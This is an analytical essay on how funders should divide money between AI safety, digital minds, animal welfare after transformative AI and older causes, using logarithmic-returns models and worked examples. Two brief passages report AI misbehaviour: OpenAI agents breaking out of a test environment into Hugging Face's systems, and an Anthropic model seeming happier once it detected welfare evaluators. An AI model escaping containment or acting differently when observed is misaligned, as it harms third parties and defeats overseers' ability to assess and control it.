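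Some people who enter the field add more than others. One respondent to the leaders' survey thought that most AI safety fellowships act as internship programmes for AI companies, and that it was much more important to recruit experienced people who could found and run competent organisations. Such people are expensive, so Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to raise salaries to compete for them. It is also looking for founders among the staff of AI companies. Goolsbee's warning about research budgets applies here, because higher pay adds nothing if safety organisations only hire from each other. It does more good if it attracts somebody who would otherwise have made AI systems more powerful.

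Money can also help existing teams do more, by paying for computing or, increasingly, for AI systems that do some of the research. It can keep a team ready for a crisis too. In November 2025, Coefficient Giving awarded $36.6 million to Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that people can't fully trust. The following July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR, another independent group, and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days investigating on OpenAI's premises with two METR researchers. Like the Harvard team of 1991, both groups already had the expertise. Redwood had existed since 2021 and might have been able to help without the grant, but no funder could have created such a group in July.

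This is also why Coefficient Giving thinks that money now is worth more than money in two years. Organisations need time to hire and plan, and a larger field could make better use of a later surge in donations. Suppose the field's stock reaches $4 billion by the end of 2026 and then grows by the amounts in Chuzeville's scenario. By the end of 2028 the stock would be about $11 billion, so under logarithmic returns a dollar would do about a third as much good as at the end of 2026. If the field couldn't spend all the money by then, an extra dollar might do nothing for years. A donor who expects the surge should therefore give early, mostly to things that increase absorptive capacity. If the surge doesn't happen, there won't be enough money to employ some of the people trained with the early donations.

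### Old and new kinds of safety research

The field's average age doesn't show how widely its parts differ. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, conceptual foundations and strategy made up 67 per cent of the field's notable events in 2005–2013 but only 6 per cent in 2024–2026, while technical work rose to about 60 per cent. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner would make decisions, was one of the field's first subjects. The entries in McAleese's list add up to 8 people still working on it, compared with about 120 on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI system.

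A funder would call agent foundations mature if they judged it by age, and neglected if they judged it by current staff. Neither description is enough to decide whether it deserves money, because the selection objection also applies within a single field. Researchers may have left because AI developed in a direction that made the old theory less useful, or because experiments on real systems are easier to publish and fund.

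Work outside the field matters more for some parts of AI safety than for others. Many academics study how to make AI systems reliable or easier to understand without catastrophe in mind. Around 2020, by a rough estimate, between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists were working on AI. If 2 per cent of the work of 90,000 academics bears on safety, and that work is 80 per cent less useful than research aimed directly at the problem, they contribute the equivalent of 360 full-time safety researchers, on top of the roughly 620 in McAleese's technical count. Both percentages are guesses. Under logarithmic returns, an additional researcher would then be worth a little over a third less than the count of 620 alone implies.

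Some safety researchers think this gives outsiders too much credit, because the hardest problems need people who are trying to solve them. One guessed that the dedicated field had done about 70 per cent of the useful work. Even then, outsiders' work would reduce the value of an additional researcher by about 30 per cent, so the two estimates are close. Either adjustment lowers the score by less than half a point on 80,000 Hours' scale, where two points represent a factor of ten. Outsiders also contribute to almost every other cause, such as research on ageing, so the adjustment affects the ranking of causes even less.

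The share of outside work that helps, which the last section called f, can matter a great deal when choosing between AI safety projects. It is fairly high for making current systems reliable. A hospital that uses AI to read X-rays, for example, needs the system to work on unfamiliar images, so companies have a commercial reason to provide this whether or not anyone funds AI safety. But f is close to zero for some of the field's original questions, such as how a system far more intelligent than people might deceive them, because few companies would pay for a theory of that.

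### Research or advocacy?

Research reduces risk only if companies or governments act on it. Dickens looked at 34 areas of work, identified 77 organisations, and concluded that the field spends far too little on getting its ideas adopted. The executive summary, which Rethink Priorities prepared, puts funding for implementation, such as drafting laws and explaining the risks to officials, at less than 10 per cent of funding for all research.

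The summary calls this a quick estimate, and Dickens admits that he didn't seriously try to measure how much work goes into research and how much into policy and advocacy. He spent three months on the whole review and had no background in policy. But McAleese's list shows a similar imbalance. It has 79 people at organisations labelled as advocacy, about a tenth of the roughly 780 at technical groups and non-technical research organisations. Another 223 people work at organisations labelled "governance". Some of them surely draft rules or brief officials, so the true imbalance is probably smaller.

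Dickens thinks that more policy research would be valuable but has diminishing returns, because people already have some idea of how to regulate AI. Research also takes time, and if transformative AI is only a few years away, a consensus that takes ten years to reach will come too late. Respondents to the leaders' survey had similar priorities. When they chose up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources, advocacy and policy were near the top. Only 15 per cent chose technical safety research, which came tenth of fourteen. The objections to the survey's sample apply to this result too.

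The main counterargument is that advocacy can backfire. A clumsy campaign may turn AI safety into a partisan issue, commit a government to bad rules or damage officials' trust in researchers. Dickens himself believes that past warnings encouraged people to build powerful AI by telling them how important it would be. Funders evidently worry about this too. In 2026 the organisation that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds asked a panel of outside groups for advice on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose overall effect was disputed.

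Dickens replies that nobody can get a policy passed without advocating for it, so someone has to take the risk eventually. Waiting makes sense only if later advocacy is less likely to backfire. He had also reviewed studies of protests and found that peaceful ones tended to increase public support, although violent ones could reduce it. He infers from this that milder kinds of advocacy are probably safe, but he has no direct evidence. The protest findings may not apply to private meetings, because protests aim to change public opinion, while a meeting can fail if one official decides the visitor is not serious.

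This disagreement matters more because advocacy is a small field, where an extra dollar can do more harm as well as more good. Suppose a dollar of research does one unit of good, and a dollar of advocacy has ten times as much effect because advocacy has a tenth of the money. If the advocacy helps with probability p and does equal harm otherwise, its expected value is 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. It beats research only if p is above 55 per cent. At 75 per cent it does five times as much good as research on average, and at 45 per cent it does net harm. A funder who thinks a particular advocacy group is much more likely to help than to harm should fund it over another research grant, but one who can't tell good advocates from bad ones should not rely on neglectedness to choose.

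## Does field age favour causes that arise after transformative AI?

Causes that arise after transformative AI (TAI) receive far less money than AI safety, which would usually suggest that an additional dollar does more good there. But a funder who judges these fields by their present size could overestimate that benefit, because some of the work is useful only if people finish it before TAI arrives, and AI systems may later do much of the rest.

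### How undeveloped are the fields?

Among the causes that arise after transformative AI, digital minds probably has the best-established research field. According to 80,000 Hours' *Understanding the moral status of digital minds*, maybe a few dozen people were working on its most important questions in early 2024, with little dedicated funding. Two years later, *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds* (Birnbaum 2026) estimated that the field had fewer than 50 full-time workers and a few million dollars in funding. About 150 people had attended a conference on AI consciousness and welfare a few months earlier, which means many more people are interested in the subject than work on it full-time.

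The field's institutions are growing quickly from this small base. In 2025 Longview, Macroscopic and The Navigation Fund invited applications for research, field-building and applied work. *Digital Minds in 2025* (Caviola, Saad and Millership, 2026) describes this as the first large-scale funding call for the subject. Longview held another round in 2026. Anthropic has hired a researcher to work on the welfare of its models, and two new organisations started in early 2026. But Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which had also produced work on digital minds, closed in 2025.

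Much more money may be coming to AI welfare. Macroscopic planned to give up to $100 million across all its causes in 2026, and according to Manifund, AI welfare is one of its three priorities within AI safety. If a tenth of the $100 million went to AI welfare (an illustrative figure), the field would get $10 million, several times what Birnbaum thinks it receives in total now. Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient Giving's grants, also now seems willing to support work on digital minds.

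The field is less neglected if one counts neighbouring work. The Astera Institute plans to spend more than $600 million over ten years on how the brain produces conscious experience, thought and intelligent behaviour. If 5 per cent of that (also an invented figure) helped people tell whether an AI system is conscious, it would add $3 million a year, which could double the field's funding. The research would do little to show what legal rights a conscious AI system should have.

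The boundary of space governance as a field is also unclear. Lawyers have worked on the ownership of space since the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. MacAskill, writing for the research organisation Forethought, is concerned with two newer questions: whether a single country or company could become more powerful than the rest of the world by taking resources within the solar system, and who should own everything beyond it. He describes his ideas on this and several related subjects as "more like proof of concept" than finished proposals.

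For animal welfare after TAI, Dickens names two organisations, Compassion in Machine Learning and Sentient Futures, that try to make AI models more considerate of animals. A few others have written proposals, but these almost always assume that TAI is a long way off. Dickens says that some of the enormous problems besides AI alignment have only one person in the world working on them.

### The argument from neglectedness

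MacAskill argues for moving people from AI safety into these subjects largely because so few people work on them. Suppose AI safety receives $400 million a year and digital minds $4 million, which are round figures that fit Birnbaum's estimates. Under logarithmic returns, an extra dollar does more good in digital minds than in AI safety unless k, which combines importance and tractability, is less than a hundredth as large for digital minds as for AI safety.

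*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that a lot could still go wrong after alignment has succeeded. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. People would then have to make decisions about digital beings, resources in space and the concentration of power much faster than their institutions can cope with. They therefore reject the all-or-nothing view that AI will permanently disempower humanity if alignment fails and solve all other problems if it succeeds. Some people think k is close to zero because they hold that view.

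The chance that alignment fails lowers k, but not by enough to close a hundredfold gap. If work on digital minds achieved nothing in the cases where alignment failed, a 50 per cent chance of failure would only halve its value. Low tractability is a more serious threat. Birnbaum went to the 2025 conference thinking digital minds might be a top cause and came away more sceptical. Nobody has reliable indicators of consciousness or knows what would be good or bad for an AI system, so it is hard to tell which actions would help. Hundredfold differences in tractability are unusual, but they can occur when a field has no feasible plan, and parts of this field may not have one.

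Some of its questions are also old, and 80,000 Hours warns that work on digital minds may not be very tractable if it depends on settling what consciousness is. Others are almost untouched. In Longview Philanthropy's *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* (2026), a grantmaker says that philosophers have written far less about what it means to experience something as good or bad, and even less about what this could mean for an AI model. It is more reasonable to hope for easy early discoveries on these questions than on the nature of consciousness.

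Dickens makes a similar argument for animals. He supposes an 80 per cent chance that an AI aligned with human values will be good for animals, and so a 20 per cent chance that it won't. Work on this problem receives much less than 20 per cent as much money as AI safety. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the money already invested, a dollar therefore does more good for animals than it does in AI safety. The executive summary of his review puts funding for this work below 5 per cent of funding for AI safety, which would make the extra dollar at least four times as valuable (0.2 ÷ 0.05).

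The 20 per cent figure is only an illustration. Dickens gives reasons why the chance might be low: almost everyone cares about animals, and an advanced civilisation could probably make meat more cheaply without them. Rethink Priorities' executive summary emphasises the danger that AI will expand industrial farming, but Dickens thinks factory farming is very unlikely to survive in the long term. On his view, the danger must come mainly from something else, such as the spread of wild animals that suffer.

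The sum also leaves out the chance that AI is misaligned. Let that chance be q. An AI that is aligned but bad for animals then has a probability of 0.2 × (1 − q), and the ratio of this danger to misalignment is 0.2 × (1 − q)/q. The ratio equals Dickens's 20 per cent only if q is 50 per cent. Here is how the result changes for other values, if animals receive 5 per cent as much money as AI safety and the two problems are otherwise equal:

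| Chance of misalignment (q) | Value of a dollar for animals, relative to AI safety |
|---|---|
| 10% | 36 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 90% | 0.4 |

People who expect alignment to succeed should therefore find the argument much stronger than people who expect it to fail. Dickens thinks researchers are nowhere close to solving alignment, so his views probably imply a smaller advantage than his calculation does. He also thinks making TAI go well for animals is probably less important than preventing human extinction, which reduces the advantage further.

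Dickens's premise about funding is the safest of the three, but it too depends on where one draws the field's border. One of his favourite projects is to persuade AI companies to train their models to give weight to animal welfare, for example by giving the companies a test that measures it. This would use the same training methods that companies already use to make models helpful and harmless. The animal field's tiny budget therefore shows roughly how little persuasion is going on, but not how much work has gone into the methods. Dickens expects these methods to fail on much more capable systems, in which case the training would not protect animals. He thinks humans would not get the AI they wanted either.

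The assumption of inverse returns is the weakest premise, and Dickens says only that it "maybe" holds. A field this small could easily be below the threshold at which extra funding becomes useful. But the projects he suggests are small. He thinks three to six months of research could produce useful plans for helping animals after TAI, and one leading AI company already uses a test of animal welfare. If a few salaries can produce a useful result, a single foundation could cross the threshold.

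### Can the fields use more money?

A field with fewer than 50 workers has few people who can train newcomers. In 2026 Cambridge Digital Minds, a University of Cambridge group, ran a week-long fellowship for 15 people who wanted careers in digital minds, and paired each with a mentor beforehand. The announcement, *Apply for the Digital Minds Fellowship (Aug 3–9, Cambridge)*, warns that good research questions are harder to identify than in AI safety and that career paths are less clear. A new researcher may therefore spend a year on a question that a more experienced one would have told her to drop.

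AI safety, an older neighbouring field, has eased this shortage. *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's constitution* (2026), an issue of a newsletter on digital minds, reports that three research training programmes have run fellowships or mentoring on digital sentience. One is MATS, which mostly trains AI safety researchers. Three senior members of Eleos AI, the non-profit behind the 2025 conference, mentored there in 2026. Training people this way is cheap because the programme already exists. But the same few experts still have to do the mentoring, which takes time from their own research.

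Lack of feedback is harder to fix. Unlike a vaccine developer, someone who proposes a theory of machine consciousness may never find out whether they were right. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that none of the available tests can settle whether an AI system is conscious, according to Digital Minds Newsletter's *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI*. Without a conclusive test, a funder can count papers, conferences and newly trained researchers, but can't easily tell whether the field is getting closer to the truth.

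This problem is central to a dispute about Longview Philanthropy's fund for digital sentience, which took place in the comments on *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (2025), Longview's appeal for a different fund, the Emerging Challenges Fund. Zach Stein-Perlman, who had endorsed Longview's private fund for AI safety, felt "only barely positive" about the digital sentience fund. He feared that general field-building would recruit people to study whether today's AI systems are conscious. He wanted people to start by asking what self-replicating spacecraft might fill the universe with in the far future, and then work back to what they could do about it now.

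The fund's manager replied that the long-term future was his main goal too, but that the work would need technical researchers, lawyers, engineers and policy specialists who barely exist yet. A funder can choose which professions to recruit from and suggest topics, but has little control over what the recruits then study. About half of the fund's recent money had gone to field-building and 40 per cent to research. He estimated that a tenth of the field-building money and a quarter of the research money, or about 15 per cent of the total, had gone to work on the role of AI minds in society. He wanted this share to grow.

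Derek Shiller, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, defended the broader approach. He expects a political decision to shape which kinds of minds people create in large numbers. He thinks the best preparation would be a community with a reputation for good research and good relations with the people who will take part in that decision. Stein-Perlman admitted that he wasn't sure what anyone should be doing now and knew of no great opportunities the fund had missed.

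The history of bioethics supports both sides. Callahan could not keep his field on the broad questions he cared about, so Stein-Perlman is right to doubt that a funder can steer recruits later. But when scandals made officials look for advice, the field had experts to offer, as Shiller would hope. Stein-Perlman's admission that he can't name better grants is more worrying for a large donor than his criticism. If even a critic with strong views can't name any, the field probably lacks good projects more than it lacks a good fund manager, and doubling the fund's budget might mostly pay for more of the work he considers unimportant.

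### What difference does a deadline make?

Suppose that only what people know when TAI arrives can affect how well it goes. A dollar spent on research today adds one dollar to S, the field's stock on that date. Under logarithmic returns, that dollar is worth k/S, a formula that does not include the field's present size.

In an invented example, a field has a stock of $10 million that doubles every year, and TAI arrives in five years, when the stock will be $320 million. A funder who looks only at the field's present size would value the next dollar at k divided by $10 million, which is 32 times too high. An older field with a stock of $3 billion that receives $50 million a year has 300 times the younger field's stock today, but will have only about ten times as much when TAI arrives.

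The funder's original estimate needs no correction if early dollars cause the growth, with the field attracting new money in proportion to the work already done. An extra dollar today then becomes an extra $32 by the deadline. Early dollars probably cause some of the growth but not all of it. If the extra dollar's contribution doubles every two years instead of every year, it becomes about $5.70 by the deadline, and an estimate based on the field's size today would overstate the dollar's value by a factor of 5.7.

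The value of a grant depends partly on why the field is growing. Birnbaum attributes part of the rising interest in digital minds to the subject's status and "perceived coolness", and it has probably also grown because millions of people now talk to AI systems every day. Neither cause depends much on the next grant. Longview's call for proposals may have caused some of the growth by showing scholars that they could make a living in the field. Birnbaum compares digital minds with insect welfare, a field that may have only 10 to 15 full-time workers and little prospect of becoming fashionable. If the two fields were equally important and tractable and had the same deadline, a research grant would be better spent on the one that nobody else was about to fund.

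Nobody knows when TAI will arrive, so a dollar's expected value is an average over possible dates, and early dates weigh heavily in it. In the example, suppose TAI is equally likely to come in one year, when the stock will be $20 million, or in five, when it will be $320 million. The expected value of a dollar is the average of k/S for the two dates, or about k divided by $38 million, and the early date accounts for 94 per cent of it. This holds only if the dollar can fund work that can be finished within a year, such as a short report or a set of tests, but not a doctorate.

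Ord's advice to recruit people early and leave most specific research until later also depends on how much time is left. Someone who needs a year of training can do four years of work before a deadline five years away, but none before a deadline one year away. Recruiting therefore stops being useful before research does. In the formula, a dollar of research is worth the same whenever a funder spends it, as long as it produces results in time, so Ord's reasons for waiting, such as better tools and a clearer view of the danger, favour later research. A funder who expects TAI in five years or more should recruit now and fund most specific studies later, while one who expects it next year should skip recruiting and fund whatever research a few experts can finish in time.

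Some deadlines come well before TAI. Legislators in Ohio, South Carolina and Washington have introduced bills to ban legal personhood for AI, and research can influence those votes only if it is done beforehand. The relevant stock is therefore what people know when the vote takes place, so the field's present size is a better guide to the value of a dollar. *Digital sentience funding opportunities*, by a Longview grantmaker, argues that some early choices are likely to last, because political institutions can survive for a long time and the AI systems that shape the future may be direct descendants of today's models. But Dickens doubts that making current models friendly to animals would make later generations friendly to them too, and if he is right, at least some of these early deadlines matter little.

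### Could AI systems do the work instead?

Even research that arrives in time may be wasted if AI systems could soon do it better. Dickens set aside digital minds and several other post-TAI problems, reasoning that if TAI can help people solve them, working on them now has little benefit. If TAI can't help, for example because the first powerful systems permanently lock in society's values, there is little hope of solving these problems in time.

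Dickens concedes that transformative AI might fall between the two possibilities, far enough away for people to make progress but close enough that they have to start now. He thinks this is unlikely because it is so specific, but says he did not give it much thought and is quite uncertain about his decision.

The gap is probably wider than Dickens suggests. His dilemma treats each problem as either solved or unsolved, but partial progress can help. A government that doesn't know whether AI systems are conscious can still avoid passing a law that would be hard to repeal. Dickens makes an exception for animals because he sees projects that could help them soon. It would be fair to judge digital minds the same way, by asking whether a small team could finish something useful in time. He found no such projects in the field's research agendas, which is some evidence that none exist, though he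 did not search for long.

His preferred answer to the dilemma is to slow AI development, which would give people more time to work on all these problems at once. In the deadline calculation's example of a field that doubles every year, a one-year delay would raise the final stock from $320 million to $640 million. Without the delay, a funder would have to spend another $320 million to get the same result in that field alone. But the advantage depends on whether anyone can bring about a delay and whether the field would keep growing during it.

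MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that aligned superintelligence could solve some of the problems, but not all of them. Some will arise before it exists. In other cases, the chance to act may pass early, the first decisions may set a precedent, or institutions may take too long to change. People may also agree to share power more easily before they know who will end up with it. A more intelligent adviser would not remove this last reason, because it does not depend on intelligence.

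Space governance is a good example. MacAskill wants governments to agree that the Outer Space Treaty forbids anyone from simply seizing resources. Countries are more likely to accept this while none of them can seize much. A detailed plan for sharing out distant star systems seems less urgent, and AI systems might design a better one later. But negotiation can be slow even when the parties have a plan. Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements. Its members began negotiating permanent ones five years later, and these took another four years to come into force. If AI compressed a century of technological change into a decade, a nine-year process like this would span about ninety years' worth of change.

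People working to help animals can probably leave technical work, such as developing cheaper meat substitutes, to AI. They may still need to get people to eat the substitutes, since the meat industry can use AI too. It also matters whose values AI companies build into their models, and later systems can't change how earlier ones were trained.

The case for acting early on digital minds depends on whether early norms last. Birnbaum cites the philosopher Andreas Mogensen's suggestion that factory farming may persist largely because it became entrenched before anyone had thought seriously about whether it was right. If it had been proposed from scratch, people would probably have rejected it. Birnbaum also gives the opposite argument, that moral concern often collapses once it requires sacrifice. People who are generous towards AI systems today may change their minds when those systems take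 their jobs. Both arguments rest only on analogy, so a funder can't rely much on either. Early norms are presumably more likely to last when they suit the companies that have to follow them.

A lasting norm can also be a mistake. In the audio version of the 80,000 Hours article *Understanding the Moral Status of Digital Minds*, Fenwick warns that people could force beings that can suffer into servitude, or give dangerous systems freedom out of concern for feelings the systems don't have. This is a reason to fund work that keeps decisions open. For example, MacAskill suggests that major new institutions should need reauthorisation after a set period. People can design this requirement without knowing whether AI systems are conscious, so it avoids Dickens's worry that there is no time to find out.

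How much of the research can wait depends on how good AI systems become at doing it. Anthropic says that its model Claude now writes more than 80 per cent of the code that goes into the company's systems. The Digital Minds Newsletter also quotes the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who sees a chance of about 60 per cent that AI will be able to design its own successor by the end of 2028. A critic in the same issue calls such talk a "hype train", and a company's claims about its own product deserve some suspicion. Still, a funder who pays for a ten-year research programme today should expect AI systems to do a growing part of it.

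AI research on this scale would quickly reduce the value of earlier human work. In another invented example, a field has a stock of $320 million when TAI arrives, and AI systems then do the equivalent of $3 billion of research in six months. By the end, an extra dollar spent before TAI is worth only about a tenth as much. The early research would then matter mainly for decisions that people make during those six months. There could be many of these, because at the pace MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, six months would bring roughly as much technological change as five years do now.

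An AI system that is good at programming may not be good at philosophy. Programmers can run code and mathematicians can check proofs, but nobody has an agreed way to check a theory of consciousness. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up subjects that advance by pure reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, more than subjects that need slow experiments. The philosophy of mind should advance quickly by that standard, but AI systems might produce thousands of new arguments without reducing disagreement among philosophers.

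Research on whether AI systems have feelings also calls for caution because companies train their models in how to talk about their own experience, so the models' answers may reflect only what the training rewarded. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that, in internal measurements, one of Anthropic's models looked markedly happier once it detected that the company's welfare team was asking. He takes this as a sign that models are learning to do well in such assessments. Anthropic's report on its latest models notes that they were unusually sceptical of their self-reports and asked researchers to check them against evidence of their internal states.

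Birnbaum argues that even if AI could solve the problem, people may not be able to trust its solution without having done much of the work themselves. This favours research on whether models can report their internal states accurately, which Longview also requested in its 2026 funding round. People need a way to check those reports before they rely on AI systems to study AI welfare, and they can already test such methods on existing models. A general theory of consciousness is less urgent, and a funder who left it to later researchers would probably lose little.

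## How should a funder divide money between young and old fields?

A funder who wants to do as much good as possible should divide money so that the last dollar does equal good in every funded field. If the last dollar did more good in one field than in another, moving some money there would do more good overall. A field should get nothing if even its first dollar would do less good than the last dollar given elsewhere.

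If returns are logarithmic, the next dollar in a field is worth w/S, where S is the field's stock and w is its weight (importance times tractability). The weight is the constant k from the earlier formulas, rescaled to make fields easy to compare.

### A worked allocation

Suppose a funder has $100 million to divide among three fields. All the figures are invented.

| Field | Weight (w) | Stock (S) | Value of the next dollar (nuclear risk = 1) |
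|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | 0.6 | $900 million | 10 |
| Nuclear risk | 0.2 | $3 billion | 1 |
| Digital minds | 0.2 | $20 million | 150 |

All $100 million goes to digital minds. Even after that, the next dollar there would do 2.5 times as much good as it would in alignment. The funder would have to give digital minds $280 million before the next dollar did equal good in both fields.

But a field that has received $20 million in its whole history probably can't spend five times as much at once. If it can spend only $15 million, the other $85 million goes to alignment. Nuclear risk would still get nothing until alignment's stock reached $9 billion.

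If the weight of digital minds were 0.01 instead of 0.2, perhaps because the funder doubts that anyone can make progress, the first dollar there would do only three quarters as much good as a dollar in alignment. The full $100 million would then go to alignment.

The answer therefore depends mainly on the field's capacity and weight, which are the least certain inputs. The stock matters less and is easier to look up. In the version without a capacity limit, digital minds would still get the whole $100 million if its stock were $200 million, ten times the funder's estimate. It would get only about $13 million if its weight were a tenth of the estimate.

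Errors in a field's weight matter less when the field can absorb only a limited amount of money. If the field of digital minds can absorb only $15 million, it gets the full amount at any weight above about 0.021. Refusing it $15 million when its weight is really 0.2 loses about thirty times as much good as giving it $15 million when its weight is really 0.01, so a funder who sees more than about a 3 per cent chance that the weight is 0.2 rather than 0.01 should make the grant. But a 3 per cent chance is hard to tell from a 1 per cent chance, and the optimiser's curse applies to anyone who searches many small fields for one that passes this test.

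The calculation also assumes that wasted money does no harm. Leicht argues in *The Flood* that it can do harm. American AI safety advocacy consists of a handful of organisations with similar tactics, and he expects that a rush of money into them would provoke opponents and raise suspicion. He notes that conspicuous spending by the AI industry has already led some candidates to avoid the subject. He wants donors to build a wider range of organisations first. If he is right, a funder who estimates a field's capacity should count its independent organisations as well as its staff.

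Nuclear risk does badly in the example partly because the funder treats it as one field that does only research. It could do better if the funder measured its recurring work by annual flow and each of its newer questions by a separate stock. If the work has to be finished before TAI arrives, the relevant stock is what each field will have by then.

### How large funders decide

A funder with many programmes can apply the same rule by setting a common bar. Under the bar that Coefficient Giving uses for global health and wellbeing, a grant has to do at least 1,000 times as much good per dollar as giving money to someone who earns $50,000 a year (Davidson 2022, *Social Returns to Productivity Growth*). If every team funds all the grants above the bar and none below it, the last dollar does about equal good in every cause, and the funder doesn't have to set each cause's budget in advance.

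Davidson estimates that average spending on research and development scores 45, far below the bar, though he expects some work that promotes innovation, such as advocacy for skilled immigration, to clear it. He thinks returns were plausibly much higher in the past, when research was more neglected.

An old cause can also clear the funding bar. In *Giving Tuesday*, the blogger Zvi (2026) quotes a Coefficient Giving post about the Jones Act, a law that keeps foreign ships out of trade between American ports. According to the post, the bar implies that Coefficient Giving would spend $1.7 million for a 1 per cent chance of repealing the law ten years early. Early repeal must therefore be worth about $170 billion in the organisation's units. Campaigners have failed to repeal the law for a hundred years, but a small chance of success is enough to justify funding them when repeal is worth that much.

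Setting such a bar is harder for catastrophic risks, because a funder would need to estimate how much each grant reduces the chance of a disaster. Funders more often explain their choices by pointing to opportunities and timing. In *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Berger (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, up more than 50 per cent from the year before, and plans to grow again. He sees more good opportunities because of new technologies, cuts in government aid, and the organisation's investment in staff and new causes over the past decade. He also wants the organisation to keep betting on neglected and "sometimes weird" topics as it grows.

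In a message that appeared in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428*, Coefficient Giving said it was expanding its biosecurity grants because AI and biotechnology are advancing fast, so there may not be much time left to reduce the risk from engineered pathogens. This argument is about the deadline and would apply equally to a field of any age.

In nuclear policy, Longview Philanthropy emphasises work that will be ready when a political opportunity arises: proposals officials could adopt immediately, unofficial talks between major powers, and training for people who may enter government. It is also looking for neglected problems within the field, such as how AI affects nuclear stability. Longview evidently judges this old field by what particular projects could do next, which makes more sense than rejecting it because so much work has already been done.

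The largest donors also have to decide how much to give this year and how much to keep. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, Tuna and Moskovitz gave more than $600 million in fiscal 2025 and had about $21 billion left, enough for 35 years at that rate even without investment returns. The rule about the last dollar applies to years as well as fields. If research on digital minds can use $15 million now but $50 million three years from now, a donor can save some money for it instead of giving everything else to alignment today.

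### Paying to learn about a new field

Since the weight of a young field is so uncertain, a funder may want to spend some money learning more before making a large commitment. Karnofsky (2013), in *Deep Investigations of New Causes*, explained how the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures planned to do this. They eventually wanted a specialist programme officer for each cause to get to know its people and literature full-time, but they had nobody ready for the job.

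In the meantime, they considered hiring possible programme officers as consultants, paying groups of experts to propose a strategy, and making exploratory grants of around $100,000 with little vetting. Fifty such grants would cost $5 million, less than one per cent of what Good Ventures expected to give over its lifetime. Karnofsky guessed that many of the projects would teach them little, so they reserved the right to stop following up on any project. He also hoped that being known as ready to spend would help them attract proposals and job candidates. This is particularly useful in a field so young that people have not thought of applying for money.

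Tuna and Moskovitz started funding AI safety with a $1 million gift to the Future of Life Institute, about ten years before their grantmaker's AI budget reached hundreds of millions of dollars. They may have learned something from the early gift, but the field's growth and the progress of AI would probably have attracted their attention anyway.

Exploratory grants on this scale suit a foundation with billions of dollars. A donor who gives $1 million a year would spend a tenth of the budget on one such grant, and even more on a specialist's salary. Such a donor can instead rely on another funder's specialists, such as those at Longview Philanthropy. One of its AI programme officers covers digital minds, and the director of its nuclear programme previously led nuclear grantmaking at Carnegie for more than a decade.

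Specialists know which projects in their field are good, but they may overestimate the field's overall value because they chose to work in it and their jobs depend on its budget. A foundation should let them choose grants within a field, but have someone else decide how much the field gets.

### Small grants or long pledges?

Once a funder has chosen a field, the right size of grant depends partly on whom the grant has to attract. Two successful American policy institutes began with very different sums. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, founded in response to deep federal budget cuts, received $175,000 from its founding funder in 1981 and $150,000 the next year, with a request to find other supporters. Politicians of both parties relied on its analyses within a few years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Case Study Center on Budget and Policy Priorities*. By the mid-1980s, some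 of the largest American foundations were supporting it.

The Center for Global Development started in 2001 with a pledge of $25 million over five years, roughly fifteen times as much per year after inflation. It entered a crowded field, and an older institute with a similar mission had closed the year before. *History of Philanthropy Case Study* (Karnofsky, 2016) describes how the philanthropist Ed Scott recruited an experienced leader, Nancy Birdsall, and gave her a lot of freedom. People who were there thought the size of the pledge mattered because it showed the institute would last. One of them, Todd Moss, explained that "people are not going to leave a good job at the World Bank" if their new employer might not be able to pay them in two years. Similar institutes with less money ended up bidding for short-term contracts from governments and the United Nations.

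The $175,000 that was enough for the budget institute might have achieved nothing if a donor had offered it to the development institute. In an old field, the best people often have secure jobs, so a new organisation may need a large pledge to compete for them. But the two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, because Open Philanthropy chose to study the budget institute partly because it already seemed successful, and both institutes also had strong leaders and flexible funding.

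Funders usually start with smaller amounts in young fields. Manifund's Falcon Fund offers early animal welfare projects $25,000 to $150,000 within a week and is particularly interested in how transformative AI will affect animals, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 431*. The online listing *Longview Digital Minds* describes a 2026 call with research fellowships of $55,000 to $150,000 a year and up to $2 million for larger projects.

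AI safety now has room for larger grants. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* lists grants of up to $2 million to develop an idea, up to $20 million to build an organisation, and more for exceptional teams with a strong record. Funders can save a great deal by giving money in stages. If ten teams each receive $2 million to develop an idea, and two of the ideas prove good enough for another $20 million each, the total is $60 million. Giving all ten teams $20 million at the start would cost $200 million.

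The disadvantage of funding in stages, as Moss described, is that a senior scientist with a permanent post probably won't accept a one-year grant, though a young researcher may. A funder should therefore use stages when it doubts the idea, and a long pledge when it trusts the idea but has to recruit people who would be giving up secure jobs.

The first grant to an organisation can look very valuable in retrospect. The forum post *When you donate can matter more than where* claims that the first donation to MATS was worth orders of magnitude more than a donation to it today. This may be true, but nobody knew at the time that MATS would succeed. If only one in a hundred similar programmes did as well, and the rest achieved nothing, the average first donation would be worth a hundredth as much as the one to MATS.

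### When should a funder leave a field?

A funder should leave a field when its money would do more good elsewhere, whether or not the programme has reached its planned end. Longview Philanthropy regularly asks whether it would make a grant again and whether the grant has changed its view of that area of work. The second question matters more for deciding whether to leave, because a grant can fail in a good field if the grantee was a poor choice.

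When a donor leaves a field, additional money from other donors also does more good there. Suppose donors give $45 million a year to recurring work in an old field with logarithmic returns, and one donor provides $15 million of it. If that donor leaves, total funding falls by a third and the next dollar does 1.5 times as much good as before. The donor should leave completely only if a dollar does at least 1.5 times as much good elsewhere as it does in the field today. If it does only 1.2 times as much, the donor should cut its contribution to $7.5 million.

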